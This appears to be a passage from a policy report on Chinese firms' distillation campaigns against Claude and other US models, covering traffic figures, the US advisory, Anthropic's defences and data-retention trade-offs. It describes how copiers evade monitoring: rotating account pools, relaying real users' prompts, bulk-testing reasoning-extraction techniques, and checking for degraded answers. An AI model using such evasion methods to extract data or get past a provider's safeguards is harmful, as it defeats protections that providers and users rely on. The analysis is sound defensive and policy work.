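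Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. In that letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). This period overlaps with the one covered by the much larger September figure, so the difference may reflect a surge in copying, better detection or both.

The amount of traffic per account varied enormously. The averages below assume that every account was active throughout the period.

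| Activity | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, as counted in June | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting and cleaning reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | 10 days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

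A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have slowed Alibaba at its peak and probably missed most of the rest. Bans also had little lasting effect on Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to another pool of accounts when Anthropic closed one of nearly 5,000. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a correctly identified account did not always lead to a single company.

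Moonshot's traffic was hard to recognise for a different reason. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because these prompts came from real users, a monitor would have had little to detect except the later attempts to extract reasoning.

A copier can also avoid querying the service at all. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that the service's purpose was to collect conversations for training. A provider that finds such a reseller can cut off the supply of transcripts but cannot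 recall those already sold.

Another company used Claude to test Anthropic's defences. It sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, then launched a larger attack with the techniques that worked. Anthropic says it rejected the vast majority. Even a filter that stopped 99% of 12,000 techniques would leave the attacker with 120 that still worked.

### The joint advisory

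The US government made its own accusations in 2026. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned that copying let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account of the practice so far.

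The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses outside China. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They made three recommendations to American AI companies:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including usage that is too heavy for the type of subscription
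- subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copying brings them less benefit
- share intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to many models

CyberInsider lists more of the advisory's warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, and one account used from many network addresses. Honest customers can produce all of these. A start-up launching a product may open an account and reach its limit the same afternoon, and its software may run all night.

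At least one of the advisory's detailed claims cannot be right as written. The agencies say that, between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Anthropic did not mention Fable in its September account of Moonshot's campaign. These problems do not undermine the general accusation, which matches what several companies have reported separately, but they are a reason to be careful with the claims about particular models.

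### Anthropic's results in October

The best results so far come from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the measure was reasoning tokens, and copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

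*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers in Anthropic's defences. First, the preserved-thinking change restricts who can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning and how. Second, a two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language or write it inside special tags. Third, accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

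Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that refers to individual requests, a developer who sends 50,000 a day could have up to 50 wrongly blocked, and would be charged for them. Developers whose products translate or reformat a model's working are probably affected more than those who summarise invoices, because their requests are more likely to resemble an attacker's. Some honest developers also had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of a conversation.

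These results mainly concern hiding reasoning, and provide much less evidence about whether monitoring can stop someone from copying ordinary answers. Anthropic measured what copiers lose without the reasoning. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. One trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so it was still a capable programmer. Without the same model's score before distillation, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit the summaries passed on.

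A large percentage cut can also leave a lot of data. If a campaign of 151 million exchanges lost the reasoning from 99% of them, it would still have the reasoning from about 1.5 million. Lambert estimated that a typical distillation training set had around a million prompts. The comparison is rough because one long coding task can involve dozens of exchanges, but a 90% cut would leave the reasoning from about 15 million.

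Some copiers will switch to another provider. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic's defences therefore protected Fable in this case but did not stop Zhipu from distilling a leading American model. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in October and urged other developers to adopt similar protections.

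It also acknowledged that providers have a financial reason to do nothing, because copiers pay for their queries. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copiers away.

### How reliable are the figures?

Nearly all the numbers come from the companies that say they are victims. These companies hold the logs and decide which accounts count as fraudulent, and outsiders cannot check their attributions. The false positive rate also does not measure how many copiers the classifier misses.

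Missed copying could make the October reduction look larger than it was. Suppose copiers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day, of which Anthropic could see 80 million. If the visible amount fell to four million while the hidden 20 million stayed the same, Anthropic would measure a 95% reduction, but the true reduction would be 76%. The difference would be larger if some copiers had also learned to hide. But the restrictions on reusing reasoning also hinder copiers Anthropic hasn't noticed, so hidden extraction has probably fallen somewhat too.

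The companies have political and commercial interests in the subject. Anthropic argued for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in its February announcement, and in its June letter it asked the US government to penalise Chinese laboratories. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. Qian, an analyst quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, said that American beliefs about China's AI progress were shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

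A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce went further, calling the advisory groundless and an attempt to suppress competition, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. It says distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, which is fair as a general description but does not answer the accusations about false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' conversations passed on without their knowledge.

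Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) supports sanctions but takes seriously the objection that American companies are being hypocritical. These companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without the writers' permission. This weakens their moral case against copying, but it does not affect whether the copying took place.

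Some of the strongest independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. A November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

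These documents show that Chinese developers train on American models' answers and do not always hide it. They do not establish the number of fraudulent accounts, the size of the covert campaigns or how much the copying matters. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

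According to the same report, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### Comparing the responses

A ban stops an account immediately, but Just Security reports that the copier can replace it in a matter of hours, and compares private defences to triage. Bans work better when a provider links many accounts to one organisation and closes them together, as Anthropic now tries to do, although Alibaba's spare pool shows that this can also fail. A mistaken ban is the most damaging response for an honest customer whose business depends on the service, especially if the appeal is slow.

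Tighter limits do less harm than cutting off access when the provider wrongly suspects a customer, because the customer can keep working at a slower pace, but they are also less effective against a copier with thousands of accounts. Charging for blocked requests makes repeated experiments more expensive, unless the copier pays with a stolen card.

Identity checks are meant to limit the supply of accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has also strengthened checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which proxy services often exploited. But Uren, citing Zilan Qian's profile of the trade, describes sellers who forge identity documents and agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit people for in-person checks.

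This trade is larger than the copying campaigns. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China use it to reach American models, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price. Sellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription between several people, and selling the logs to model developers. They sometimes charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one. Identity checks raise the price of a new account, but judging by the discounts, the increase did not seem to be enough to close the market by July 2026. The checks also require honest users to hand over personal documents, and exclude some who have none.

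Deliberately worse answers have a different advantage, because a copier who does not notice them may keep collecting bad data instead of opening a new account. Google says its real-time defences can already reduce the performance of student models. However, CyberInsider reports that copiers run quality checks to detect altered answers, and experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can repair much of the damage from mild alterations. An honest customer flagged by mistake probably has no such checks and would be safer with a visible block. Degraded answers therefore make sense only when the provider has strong evidence against the account.

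Sharing indicators such as network addresses and payment details helps most against campaigns that span several companies. Anthropic used reports from other firms to confirm some of its February findings, and the White House has promised to pass on information about foreign campaigns. Sharing does not harm ordinary users directly, but if one provider wrongly flags a customer, others can repeat the mistake.

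Uren doubts that any of this will stop the copying, because the trade in accounts is profitable and has many customers besides AI companies. Just Security argues that copiers will continue as long as they face no serious penalty. It proposes placing them on the US trade blacklist, then barring American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for AI training, and finally cutting them off from the US financial system. It accepts that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

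The US government has been reluctant to go that far. Uren notes that in June it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In November it announced further limits on chip sales to China, shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Chip limits make it harder to train a large model, but they also make copying more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

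### Monitoring and promises to delete data

Monitoring works best when a provider keeps customers' queries, but some businesses pay for zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers after handling them. Law firms and hospitals have reason to want this to protect confidential information, and someone copying a model has reason to want it to avoid detection.

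A provider that deletes prompts can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, which is enough to block a crude attempt to extract reasoning, but it cannot compare requests over time. Anthropic's data-analyst prompt was harmless by itself and became evidence of copying only when thousands of variations appeared across many accounts. If the provider has deleted the earlier prompts, an investigator who becomes suspicious in July cannot see what the same accounts asked in May.

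A provider can delete what customers wrote and still keep their payment methods, network addresses and request times, which provided much of the evidence in February. It could also store a hash of each prompt, which would reveal exact repeats but not the reworded versions that copiers send. An embedding would reveal both, but it would also preserve much of the prompt's meaning, so a customer might reasonably think that storing it broke a promise to delete their prompts.

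Anthropic has argued for keeping data when the danger is high enough. In its September report, it listed abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked biology researchers had avoided its controls. It also said safe access to advanced biological skills would require some retention, along with checks on users and their institutions. The argument is weaker for distillation, where the immediate loss is usually commercial, although Anthropic also warns that copied models can pass on dangerous skills without the original safeguards.

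Copying campaigns have also exposed private data from the copiers' own users. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude, including names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. Moonshot's customers could not have known that their requests were going to an American company. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, had asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Another had included working passwords for several Chinese companies.

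Anthropic published these details to show how copiers had treated their users. They also show how much Anthropic's own investigators can see. If a detector wrongly flags an honest company and the provider has kept that company's conversations, someone may read equally private material while checking the flag.
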